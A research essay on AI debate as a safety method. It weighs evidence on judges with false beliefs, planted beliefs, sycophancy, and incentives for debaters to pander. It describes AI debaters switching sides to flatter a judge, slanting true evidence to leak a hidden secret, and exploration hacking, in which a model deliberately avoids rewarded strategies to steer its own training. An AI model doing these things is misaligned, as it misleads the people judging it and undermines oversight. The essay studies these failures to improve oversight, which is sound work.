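There is direct evidence that prompted beliefs are shallow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements into the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, another small open model, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. In one test, the model went along with the false statement in 30% of its answers, but in only 8% of its answers did it do so without naming the prompt as its source. They also used a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and it produced words like "false" and "incorrect" far more often when the prompt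 contained a false statement than when it contained no statement. The model seems to have gone along with the claim while still representing it as false.

Synthetic document finetuning is a deeper way to plant a false belief. Researchers write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then train the model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared ways of planting beliefs. According to Sutradhar and Roger, only synthetic document finetuning produced beliefs that the model applied to related questions, defended when challenged and represented internally like things it knew. The most important factors were that the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions making the claim mattered much less.

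Sutradhar and Roger also tested how well models hold planted beliefs when challenged. A user asked the model whether it was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. Models trained on documents about the false claim stuck to it most often, and the ordinary model with the claim in its prompt gave it up most easily. The training also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, but a judge trained this way would still be a far better stand-in for a confident believer than a prompted one.

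Obedience to the prompt could bias Carro and colleagues' results in either direction. A model that is only playing a part may keep the false answer because the prompt told it to, which would make debate look less effective than it is. But it may also drop the answer at the first good argument, because everything else it knows supports the honest debater. That would make debate look more effective than it is, since a person who sincerely believes that supersonic aircraft don't exist has no memory of Concorde for the debater to appeal to.

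### Holding on and giving way

Models also respond oddly to disagreement when nobody has planted a false belief in them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then showed the model an answer from an adviser, described as another model with an accuracy between 50% (guessing) and 100%, and let it answer again. They made up the adviser so that they could control its answers.

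The main results come from Gemma 3 12B. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the prompt hid its first answer, but only 39.2% if the prompt displayed it. Displaying the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it when the adviser offered no opinion.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its answer far too easily. An adviser who is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, so disagreement from this adviser should lower a confidence of 95% to 89% and leave the answer unchanged. Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 96%. An adviser with 50% accuracy provides no information, yet Gemma still switched more than half the time when one disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above 77%. Across all accuracy levels, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes'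 rule prescribes, while agreement moved it by about the right amount.

GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B showed both tendencies, though newer models may behave differently. The latitude task also differs greatly from a debate, because the adviser gives an opinion without an argument, while a debate judge hears one debater argue for its first answer and another argue against it.

A seemingly minor design choice may have lowered the correction rates somewhat. Carro and colleagues' final prompt repeated the judge's earlier answer, which, on Kumaran and colleagues' evidence, should make a judge stick to that answer whether it is right or wrong. This can't be the main explanation, though, because judges with a false belief gave up four-fifths of their right answers. The assigned belief evidently had a stronger effect.

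Models usually drop a mistake they can easily check, even when it is presented as their own answer. In a simpler task, choosing which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues showed a model a wrong answer as if it were the model's own. The model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its real one.

### From AI judges to people

None of these judges is a good substitute for a mistaken person. Rahman and colleagues found that their persona judges' verdicts after debates matched those of the people they imitated 66.1% of the time. A judge who is right about 78% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Judges without personas agreed with the humans slightly more often, at 67.9%. Giving the model a person's politics and views on vaccines didn't help it predict which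 claims that person would get wrong after a debate.

The larger models knew most of the right answers and had been told to ignore them, whereas Carro and colleagues' human judges mostly had no firm view to begin with. Neither group resembles someone who has believed a falsehood for years and built other beliefs on it, so the low correction rates in the table and the 78.5% are both poor evidence of whether debate works on such people.

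The results bear more directly on automated training, where the judge is a model. A developer could delete a false claim from the system prompt, but a model trained to predict human verdicts would pick up people's false beliefs from thousands of examples, much as a model picks up a planted claim from thousands of documents. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, beliefs planted through documents survived push-back best.

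## Why a debater might argue for what the judge already believes

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers told one debater to argue for the true answer. In the 2018 protocol, the debaters choose their own answers, so both might argue for false ones. If the judge is sure of a false answer, a debater may do better by giving that answer than by trying to correct the judge.

### Tailoring and pandering

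Suppose the question is whether the traveller can get a passport in time for Bali. The traveller, who is the judge, is 95% sure that the passport office never expedites applications. Bob knows that it does, and that the traveller distrusts newspapers but trusts official forms. So he ignores a good article about two-week passports and points to the box on the application form for the expedited fee. Bob is tailoring his argument to the judge, but his answer is still yes. He would be pandering if he answered no because the traveller already believes it.

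An honest debater often has to tailor their arguments to the judge. To correct a firmly held false belief, Bob needs premises that the judge believes even more firmly. The form might provide such a premise for this traveller, but the newspaper article wouldn't. However, once Bob knows what the judge believes, he also knows which answer would please them.

### What models choose when they know the judge

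Before their work on planted beliefs, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether models use such knowledge to pander, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They collected 300 questions with no agreed correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

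Each question came with a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. A model that put duty ahead of revenge, for example, might face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The prompt gave the model the goal of convincing this judge and let it choose which side to defend.

Models rarely abandoned their own view when the prompt didn't describe a judge, but did so far more often when it described such a judge (p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). Claude and Gemini switched more in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more in debate, so expecting an opponent didn't consistently reduce pandering.

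The prompt made winning the goal, so the models may only have been following it. But training debaters on verdicts would give them the same goal, and these models hadn't even had that training. A bigger limitation is that the questions had no right answers, and a model might give up its opinion on a dilemma more readily than a fact it has learned.

#### Did pandering work?

The experiment doesn't show whether the models were right to switch, because the judge, a weaker model (Claude 3.5 Haiku), never saw the description of the judge it was supposed to play and was prompted to be objective.

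Carro and colleagues measured whether debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs. Every pair of models debated every question, with each model taking both sides. The researchers used the verdicts to calculate Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point gap means the higher-rated side has 10 to 1 odds of winning. When both debaters wrote at the same time, o3 was rated +110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 +12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini −88.3. By these ratings, o3 should beat Gemini about 76% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed than against it.

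Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when they gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for the debater's own view and one against it, GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against it as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

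A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. The four models seem to have shared many views. For example, they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted. If Claude 3.5 Haiku shared these views, a debater arguing for its own belief was also arguing for the judge's. Swapping sides doesn't remove this problem, because the judge would favor the same answer whoever defended it. Consistent with this explanation, the judge picked the same answer about 85% of the time across repeated debates on the same question, with different debaters and the sides swapped. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

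If so, the study is better evidence that debaters have an incentive to pander than that honest arguments are strong. The debaters did well when they argued for answers the judge already favored, even though GPT-5 didn't rate their arguments for those answers as the better ones.

### How much tailoring adds

Rahman and colleagues tested tailoring in debates before persona judges. The debaters knew the judge's persona in only one of two conditions. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the debaters could use this knowledge to choose their arguments, but not to pander by choosing the side the judge favored.

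The judges' accuracy was 78.5% when both debaters had the persona and 77.3% when neither did. Rahman and colleagues report no significance test for this gap, and with a few hundred debates in each condition, chance could easily produce it. The gap also doesn't measure how well tailoring persuades, because if tailoring helped both debaters equally, accuracy would stay about the same.

Studies of persuasion by a single AI avoid this cancelling, and their results are mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that people moved towards its position were about 80% higher than with a human opponent. Without these details, its advantage wasn't significant. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational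 AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 77,000 people and found that personalising the conversation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average, far less than training the models to be persuasive did.

The larger study deserves more weight, so knowing who the judge is probably adds little to an argument. Knowing *why* this judge holds this false belief might add more, because much of the effect of the conspiracy dialogues came from answering people's own reasons. Telling debaters about the judge doesn't seem worth the risk, since Rahman and colleagues found almost no gain in accuracy from it, and in Carro and colleagues' study a description of the judge led models to change sides.

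### Sycophancy in single assistants

In ordinary AI assistants, pandering is called sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user believes at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced it partly to the ratings used in training, since people were more likely to prefer a response that matched their views. Sycophancy has persisted in later models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better.

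We can use Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions to estimate roughly how much an adviser gains by arguing for what the judge already believes. The table shows how often the judge's final answer was the one the adviser defended.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser agreed with it | Adviser argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 121 of 135 (89.6%) | 71 of 140 (50.7%) |
| Wrong | 73 of 90 (81.1%) | 62 of 83 (74.7%) |

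An adviser who always agreed with these judges would have won about 86% of the time. One who always told the truth would have won about 84%, because the judges were usually right already and an unopposed correction usually worked. This small difference came entirely from mainstream judges. Among sceptics who started out wrong, agreeing won 72.3% of the time and telling the truth won 72.1%.

So a lone adviser did only slightly worse here by telling the truth than by agreeing with the judge. But a developer who trained an adviser on thousands of such verdicts would still reward agreement slightly more than truth, and the gap should widen for judges who are surer of their mistakes. The gap was also much wider in the debates, where one side defended the mistake. The truthful side won only a third of the time when the judge was confident and wrong.

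A debater has less chance to be sycophantic than an assistant because users tend to reveal their opinions in conversation, whereas the 2018 protocol keeps the judge silent until the verdict. A debater that knows nothing about the individual judge can only pander to what most judges believe, which protects judges with unusual false beliefs but not those with common ones.

### Why advisers agree with their bosses

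Economists have studied the same incentive in workers and newspapers. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) models a firm that needs to motivate a worker but can only judge the work subjectively, which gives the worker a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

In a simplified case, a supervisor doesn't know the truth but has an estimate of it, and pays a worker more the closer the worker's report comes to that estimate. If the worker has no idea what the supervisor thinks, the worker does best to report honestly, because the truth is the best available clue to the supervisor's estimate. A worker who has heard the supervisor's view does best to repeat it. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* concludes that a boss in this kind of model should hide their opinion until the last possible moment and discourage employees from comparing estimates. Prendergast finds that the firm may do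 better to give up incentive pay, which keeps the worker honest but removes a reason to work hard.

Debate meets the main condition, since the judge rewards the debaters without knowing the truth. Unlike the worker, though, a debater can change the opinion that decides its reward. This matters a great deal when the judge has a knowledge gap, but it hardly matters when the judge has an entrenched belief, and the debater is then in much the same position as the worker.

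An adviser may pander even if the boss doesn't reward agreement. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows how good several projects are and recommends one to a decision maker, who can also reject them all. The two have the same preferences, except that the adviser ignores the value of rejecting everything. When that value is moderate, the adviser leans towards projects that look better to the decision maker, even if both would be better off with another one. Debaters don't face this pressure when the judge has to name a winner, but a rule that let judges reject both debaters might introduce it.

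#### Agreement as a sign of quality

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) explain in *Media Bias and Reputation* why even rational readers can reward slant. They don't know how reliable a newspaper is, but they think they know roughly what the truth is. Since a reliable newspaper usually reports the truth, a report that fits readers' beliefs makes the newspaper look more reliable. Newspapers that want a good reputation therefore slant their reports towards what readers already think.

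The same arithmetic applies to debaters. Take the judge from earlier, who trusts each debater at 80% and thinks the truth is 5% likely. If Bob states the truth, the judge's trust in him should fall to 17%. If Alice states the falsehood, which the judge thinks is 95% likely, trust in her should fall only to 79%. It falls slightly because an unreliable debater would have said the same thing. The judge should therefore find Alice far more credible than Bob before either has offered any evidence.

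In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slant shrinks when readers later find out what really happened. A debate judge rarely finds out, at least on the questions for which developers would want debate. Competition can also reduce slant between newspapers, and whether it does so between debaters depends on what each gains by arguing against the judge's belief when its opponent does not. The model assumes that audiences think sources may be honest, which fits debate less well. A judge who knows that the debaters are only trying to win should not trust either one more because of its opening answer.

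### Why an adviser who disagrees works harder

In some economic models, disagreement also makes an adviser more useful. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a decision maker who relies on an adviser for evidence. Both want the decision to match the facts, but they start with different beliefs about them. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, and can hide findings but not fake them. Advisers who disagree more with the decision maker look harder.

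The main reason is a motive to persuade. Let the decision maker's best guess be 0 and the adviser's be *μ*. Both give new evidence a weight of *ρ* between 0 and 1 and their prior beliefs the rest. Without evidence, the adviser expects the decision to miss the truth by *μ*. With it, the remaining disagreement is only (1 − *ρ*)*μ*. Losses grow with the square of the error, so if both can see the evidence, the adviser's gain from finding it is

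uncertainty removed + *μ*² − (1 − *ρ*)²*μ*²

An adviser who agrees with the decision maker gains from gathering evidence only because it leads to a better decision. An adviser who disagrees also expects the evidence to bring the decision maker closer to his view. He hides findings that hurt his case, but the decision maker treats silence as a bad sign, which gives him another reason to look for evidence he can present. Che and Kartik show that, despite the hidden evidence, the decision maker does better with an adviser who disagrees at least slightly than with one who fully agrees.

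Debaters also want a particular verdict, and Che and Kartik extend the model to advisers who want a higher or lower decision than the facts justify. A preference of *b* adds the term 2*ρbμ* to the formula. The table gives the total gain from finding evidence when *ρ* is one half and the uncertainty removed is 0.5.

| Adviser | *μ* | *b* | Gain from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and has no preference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
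| Agrees but wants a higher decision | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Disagrees and has no preference | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Disagrees and wants the decision to move the same way | 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Disagrees but wants the decision to move the other way | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |

This is encouraging for debates with assigned sides. A debater who knows the truth resembles the fourth row when assigned to defend it and the last row when assigned to defend the judge's mistake. The honest debater should search harder for evidence, because it expects evidence to help its case while the dishonest one expects it to hurt its own.

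This encouraging result doesn't extend to debaters who choose their own side. Che and Kartik's advisers are all worse off when the decision is wrong, but a debater rewarded only for winning has no stake in whether the decision is right, and can avoid searching for evidence by agreeing with the judge. Evidence in the model also can't be faked, which is true of Khan and colleagues' verified quotations but not of most things a debater might say.

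#### Expecting to be proved right

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a more general result about two people who disagree. If Anne and Bob both follow Bayes' rule and know each other's starting beliefs, Anne expects new evidence to move Bob towards her view on average, and she expects stronger evidence to move him further. Bob likewise expects the evidence to move Anne towards his view. The theorem requires some conditions on the beliefs and the evidence, but these always hold when there are only two possible answers.

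A judge gives a true claim a 5% chance, and a debater is 99% sure of it. A test favours the claim 75% of the time if the claim is true and 25% of the time if it is false. The judge expects to still be at 5% on average after the test, since nobody can expect evidence to change their own mind in a particular direction. The debater expects the judge to end up at 10.6% on average. If the test were right 95% of the time instead, the debater would expect 47%.

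So a debater who believes the truth should want the judge to see as much evidence as possible, but may still expect to lose. The weaker test has a likelihood ratio of only 3, so the truthful debater loses every time. Michael and colleagues scored debaters by the judge's final probability, which would give the truthful debater some credit for shifting the judge's belief. Even then, a debater could expect a score of 10.6% for telling the truth and 89.4% for defending the judge's mistake.

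Kartik and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the two people agree about what the evidence means. They disagree if the judge thinks Bob would produce a favourable result whatever the facts. The theorem describes a judge with a confident false belief fairly well, but it describes a judge with an entrenched one poorly.

### Slanting true evidence

A debater can argue for the right answer while appealing to the judge's other false beliefs. Suppose the traveller thinks that the passport office helps only people with friends in government. Bob wants to prove that the office expedites applications, and he has ten true stories of people who got passports in two weeks. In one of them, the applicant's senator phoned the office. Bob tells that story because it is the one the traveller will believe. The traveller correctly concludes that the office expedites applications, but becomes more confident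 that it helps only people with friends in government.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this freedom to choose among true arguments. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and picks evidence that also suggests maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked about. The verdict is correct and all the evidence is accurate.

They prove that the problem can arise even in a debate with strict rules. One debater works through a long computation, stating the probability of the next result at each step. The opponent can challenge any step, and the judge then checks it. The debater also has a secret with two possible values, and shifts every stated probability slightly up for one value and slightly down for the other. If the shift is small enough, an honest opponent has no grounds for a challenge, and the debater wins about as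 often as it would without the shift. The amount the debate reveals about the secret grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift.

The shifts have to be tiny. In the case where errors in single steps matter least to the final answer, Holland and colleagues' limit is 1 part in 2,400, so their formula guarantees a substantial leak only after about six million steps. The result therefore shows that such a leak is possible, but doesn't estimate the danger in a three-round debate. It also concerns how much a debate reveals about a hidden fact, not whether the debater flatters the judge. Holland and colleagues mention a version in which the debater steers the judge towards a chosen belief, which is closer to Bob's senator, but they don't analyse it.

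Slanting an argument in ordinary language takes far fewer words, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues showed with accurate but misleading conversations about conspiracy theories. Holland and colleagues' remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average of many recent steps, which exposes a steady drift too small to see in any single step. In their formal debate, this cuts the slanting debater's chance of winning to under 1%, but it gives the judge more work. The remedy also requires the judge to be able to compare each stated probability with a correct one, and no such standard exists for how many stories about senators a debater should tell.

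## When agreeing with the judge's false belief is a stable outcome

A newspaper that slants its reports towards what its readers believe may lose some readers to a competitor that reports the truth. Debaters could face the same pressure. Suppose Alice and Bob have both learned to tell the traveller that the passport office never expedites applications. Whether they keep saying this depends on how often Bob would win if he alone told the truth.

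### A game with two answers

In the simplest case, both debaters know the truth, and each chooses whether to argue for it or for the judge's false belief. If they choose different answers, the truthful debater wins with probability *w*, the head-to-head win rate. If they choose the same answer, they argue for it equally well and each wins half the time. The table shows one debater's chance of winning.

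| | Opponent tells the truth | Opponent asserts the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Debater tells the truth | ½ | *w* |
| Debater asserts the falsehood | 1 − *w* | ½ |

When both debaters assert the falsehood, each wins half the time, and a debater who switched to the truth would win with probability *w*. If *w* is at most one half, neither gains by switching, and the outcome is a confirming equilibrium. When both tell the truth, a debater who switched to the falsehood would win with probability 1 − *w*, so neither gains by switching if *w* is at least one half. Agreement on the truth and agreement on the falsehood are therefore both stable only if *w* is exactly one half.

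So a small change in *w* can reverse the result. If the truth beats the judge's false belief 45% of the time, an experiment with assigned sides will look like a partial success, because debate corrects nearly half the judges. But if debaters choose their own answers, both will learn to assert the falsehood, and debate will correct nobody. At 55%, both will learn to give the true answer, even to people who don't believe it.

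The table also shows that a debater gains *w* − ½ by telling the truth instead of the falsehood, whichever answer the opponent gives. If *w* is below one half, telling the truth is therefore the worse choice even against an honest opponent. Debaters in a confirming equilibrium would not switch to the truth even if they could coordinate.

For a single judge, *w* is the probability that the debate produces enough evidence to change the verdict. If the debaters are rewarded according to the judge's final probability instead of the verdict, the same condition applies, with the expected final probability replacing *w*. In the earlier example of a test that is right 95% of the time, the truthful debater expected the judge to end at 47%, so the falsehood would still be barely stable.

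Real questions have more than two answers. An answer is stable if no alternative beats it more than half the time, and the stable answer may be neither the truth nor what the judge first believed. Bob could say that the office expedites applications only in medical emergencies. That might beat "never" 60% of the time, because it accounts for the leaflet that mentions expedited service, and beat the truth 60% of the time, because it is closer to what the traveller thinks. Both debaters would then settle on the half-truth, however well the truth does against "never". (These figures are invented.)

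The debaters may also be mistaken. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it could classify answers as right or wrong better than the judge could alone. Two debaters who share the judge's error will sincerely agree with the judge, regardless of how often the truth would have won a debate. This could well happen when the debaters and the judge are similar models. Kenton and colleagues list as a limitation of their training experiment that the judge and the model it supervised had similar architectures and training data.

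### Errors that judges share

Because the judge says nothing until the verdict, a debater in the 2018 protocol has to choose the answer that does best across all the judges it might face. Let *s* be the share of judges who hold the false belief, *c* the correction rate, and *k* the share of initially right judges who stay right, which is one minus the harm rate. Then

*w* = *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *k*

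and, if *c* is below one half, the truth pays until *s* reaches (*k* − ½) / (*k* − *c*).

Rahman and colleagues found that, among strongly confident judges in the COVID-19 debates, debate corrected 33.3% of those who started out wrong, and 86.9% of those who started out right stayed right. At these rates, if all the judges started out with the false belief, the truth would win 33.3% of the time and the falsehood would be stable. If half did, the truth would win 60% of the time. The truth and the falsehood would win equally often if about 69% did. The next table shows the same calculation for other judges.

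| Judges | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges who stay right | Share holding the false belief at which the truth stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, strong confidence | 33.3% | 86.9% | 69% |
| Rahman and colleagues, all sessions | 44.8% | 84.8% | 87% |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 35% | 89% | 73% |
| Invented judges who switch one time in ten, right or wrong | 10% | 90% | 50% |

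In the last row, judges are as likely to abandon a true answer as a false one, so debaters do best by giving whichever answer is more popular. A threshold above 50% means that wrong judges switch more readily than right ones, and the gap between those two rates measures how much debate helps judges reach the truth. For judges with low or moderate confidence, Rahman and colleagues' correction rate was at least 50%, so arguing for the truth would do at least as well as arguing for the false answer, however many of those judges were wrong.

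These thresholds are rough. Only 69 of the strong-confidence sessions began with a wrong answer, and the uncertainty in the correction rate for those sessions puts the threshold anywhere from about 57% to 87%. The rates also come from untrained debaters whose sides the researchers had assigned, and training could improve either side.

#### The same average, different errors

The condition applies to each question separately, so the average error rate doesn't show whether it holds. About 30% of Rahman and colleagues' strongly confident sessions began with a wrong answer. If judges' errors are individual, that average could come from a hundred questions on each of which 30% of judges are wrong. The truth would then win about 71% of the time on every question, and debaters would learn to tell the truth every time. If the errors are shared, the same average could come from seventy questions that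 every judge gets right and thirty that every judge gets wrong. On those thirty, the truth would win a third of the time, so the trained system would give thirty false answers.

Debaters can exploit a shared error only if they can predict it. If they couldn't distinguish the thirty questions the judge gets wrong from the seventy the judge gets right, their best policy would be to tell the truth on every question. Unfortunately, a language model trained on human writing can easily predict which falsehoods are popular.

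If the debaters knew who the judge was, they could also exploit errors particular to that judge. A debater who knows that the judge is confidently wrong should expect the truth to win 33.3% of the time, even if everyone else believes it. The motives for pandering described earlier would then apply to each mistaken judge, and two people who asked the same question could get opposite answers.

In a sketch of the safety argument that a developer using debate would have to make, UK AISI expects the judge's random errors to average out during training and worries only about systematic ones. The calculation above roughly shows how widespread a false belief has to be before it counts as systematic. Automated judging makes that threshold much easier to reach. If one model judges every debate, no other judge can disagree with it, so its mistake on a question is systematic by default.

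When Carro and colleagues gave the larger AI judges a false belief in the prompt, the truthful side won between 5.6% and 26.8% of debates, depending on the judge. Debaters free to choose their answers would have had a strong incentive to assert the falsehood. With human judges, the truthful side won 57.6% of debates overall, but 44.4% when the judges were the 45 people with a false general belief. The second figure is too uncertain to show whether the truthful side would win more or less than half of such debates.

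### How training can get stuck

So far we have treated the head-to-head win rate as fixed, but it depends on how well the debaters argue, which changes during training. Suppose a debater's early, clumsy arguments for the truth win 30% of the time against an opponent defending the judge's false belief, while skilled ones would win 70%. Under optimal play, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to tell the truth, but training may never reach it.

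At the start, a debater's chance of winning is 20 percentage points lower if it tells the truth than if it asserts the falsehood, so training makes it tell the truth less often. The debaters practise defending the truth against the falsehood only when they disagree. If each tells the truth half the time, they disagree in half of their debates. Once each does so 5% of the time, they disagree in 9.5% of debates, and at 1% they disagree in only 2%. They then get too little practice to improve their clumsy arguments for the truth, which keep losing.

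A debater that could switch straight to skilled arguments for the truth would gain 20 points, so this outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. But training changes a model in small steps, and if the win rate rises in proportion to skill, a debater has to get more than halfway from clumsy to skilled before arguing for the truth wins more often than agreeing with the judge. Researchers call an outcome like this, where no small change helps but a large one would, a local equilibrium.

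UK AISI treats this as an unsolved part of its argument. The developer would have to show that training has converged on a local equilibrium and that this is close to a global one, in which no strategy does better. UK AISI acknowledges that training might get stuck at a poor local solution and says it has no good evidence against this. It considers the main danger to be exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them, whereas the clumsy debaters get stuck without intending to.

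More exploration helps only if the truth would win when both debaters argue as well as possible. If skilled arguments for the truth win 40% of the time, a debater that tries everything will correctly learn that arguing for the falsehood wins more often. UK AISI similarly notes that exploration doesn't necessarily help when the reward is bad. One of its ideas for detecting unexplored strategies is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. Researchers could freeze an Alice who always asserts the falsehood and see whether Bob learns to beat her with the truth. If he does, training was stuck. If he doesn't, either the judge favors the falsehood even against skilled arguments for the truth or Bob hasn't trained for long enough, and this test can't distinguish the two.

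Honest agreement can decay in a similar way. Irving and colleagues describe unstable training in which agents become honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to dishonest fluctuations. Two debaters who always tell the truth get no practice defending it. If their win rate against the judge's false belief gradually fell from 70% to below 50%, arguing for the falsehood would become advantageous again.

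#### Agreement hides the mistake

When both debaters assert the falsehood, they have no dispute that could show the judge the mistake. The judge may even become more confident in the falsehood. A judge who expects a capable opponent to attack any false answer will take the lack of an attack as evidence that the answer is true. Similarly, people who checked an AI's answer and found nothing against it grew more confident in it.

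The developer can't easily see the problem either. Each debater wins half the time, as two copies of the same model would if debate were working. The judge is satisfied with the answers, and nobody has an answer key for questions hard enough to need debate.

Irving and colleagues let both debaters argue for the same answer in their protocol, and regard this as an advantage because neither has to lie and neither earns a reward specifically for fooling the judge. But this freedom also lets both debaters assert a falsehood. Experiments that assign one debater to the truth can't produce an equilibrium in which both debaters confirm the judge's false belief, so they can't show how common that outcome would be.

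### Answers that predict the judge

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses which answers debaters would choose, whereas most formal work on debate concerns what a perfect judge could verify. It divides a debate into an answering phase and an argumentation phase. If both sides argue as well as possible, each pair of answers has a fixed expected payoff. Choosing an answer is then a game like the one in the table above, with a row and a column for every possible answer.

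They study a simple version called feature debate. The world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Both debaters answer at the same time. They then take turns revealing one feature each, for *N* rounds. The model leaves out lies about features, on the grounds that the opponent could point one out and the judge could check it. The judge starts with a probability for every possible world, updates by Bayes' rule, and ends with an estimate of the answer. Each debater's score is

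distance of the opponent's answer from the judge's final estimate − distance of their own answer from it

This formula doesn't include the truth. The debaters want their answers to be close to the judge's final belief. The judge will reach one estimate if the first speaker tries to raise it and the second tries to lower it, and may reach another if they swap roles. By Kovařík and Carey's Lemma 8, the best answers are all the numbers between these two estimates. A good debater predicts the judge's final belief and announces it at the start.

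This does no harm if the judge's final belief is true. Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 9 guarantees that it will be when the answer depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can then reveal all of them without the other's help. With even one more feature, the guarantee fails, and Proposition 10 shows that the error can be as large as possible in the worst case.

Suppose the passport office expedites applications only if ten conditions all hold, and the traveller gives each an independent 50% chance, so the traveller starts with a 1 in 1,024 probability that the service exists. All ten conditions do hold. In a five-round debate, the truthful debater can demonstrate five of them, raising the probability to 1 in 32, or about 3%, while the opponent talks about something else. Both debaters would therefore answer "3%" from the beginning. With ten rounds, both would answer "100%".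 The traveller's prior belief was reasonable, but the debate was too short to overcome it.

#### Where the prior belief stays in the answer

Kovařík and Carey also consider arguments that are independent pieces of evidence, like those in the earlier calculations with odds. Both debaters use their strongest arguments first, and there is only one equilibrium answer:

odds in the answer = judge's prior odds × ratios of the *N* best arguments for ÷ ratios of the *N* best arguments against

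Suppose a judge gives a true claim odds of 1 to 19, and each debater has three arguments. Each argument for the claim multiplies the odds by 3, and each argument against it divides them by 1.5. After all six arguments the odds are 8 to 19, so both debaters will say the claim has about a 30% chance of being true. If they had to answer yes or no, both would say no.

A judge with a confident false belief has a prior that doesn't match how the world usually is. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling such a judge in future work but don't analyse one, though they remark that the failures they found in worst-case worlds might become the norm with a biased judge. Their results do allow some predictions. If the debaters have time to reveal everything the answer depends on, the prior no longer matters, unless it gave the truth no chance at all. The prior always affects the final odds when the evidence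 is independent. A judge whose starting odds on the truth are 19 times too low will end with odds 19 times too low after any number of rounds, and will favour the truth only if the evidence is one-sided enough to outweigh that error.

One of Kovařík and Carey's suggestions for detecting bad debates wouldn't help here. They prove that the advantage of speaking last equals the distance between the two answers, and suggest being suspicious of a debate if reversing the order of speakers changes the outcome much. But in the example with ten conditions, both debaters answer 3% whoever goes first, which is wrong by 97 points.

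The model also favours the truth because the judge accepts every revealed feature as genuine, unlike the traveller who decides that Bob is lying. Proposition 9 may therefore hold for a judge with a confident false belief but not for one whose belief is entrenched. A dishonest debater can also stall. In one of Kovařík and Carey's constructions, the dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem with the true answer, and the honest one has to use one or more rounds to explain it away. During those rounds, the judge's prior belief goes unchallenged.

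### Does an honest judge reward honesty?

Feature debate assumes a judge who works out the probabilities and scores the debaters accordingly. In the alignment research forum post *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) doubts that debaters have good incentives when the judge simply rules for the side that seems more likely to be right.

In this example, Alice and Bob debate the sum of a long list of numbers before a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The debaters are supposed to keep halving the list until the judge can check a single sum, as in the earlier example of counting primes. A judge who distrusts both debaters gets many unverified claims and one or two sums they can check, which is too little to decide by. A judge who trusts the system knows that if Alice answers first, she can take the right answer and leave Bob with a wrong one, so the judge expects Bob's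 objections to be lies and discounts them even when they are sound. Either way, Alice gains little by breaking the sum down, and each extra claim gives Bob something to attack.

A judge with a false belief behaves like the trusting judge, except that they trust whichever debater agrees with them. abramdemski also points out that an honest judge gives no credit for a better argument that leaves the verdict unchanged, so early in training the debaters can't learn gradually. A confident false belief makes this worse, because arguments for the truth have to improve further before they change the verdict.

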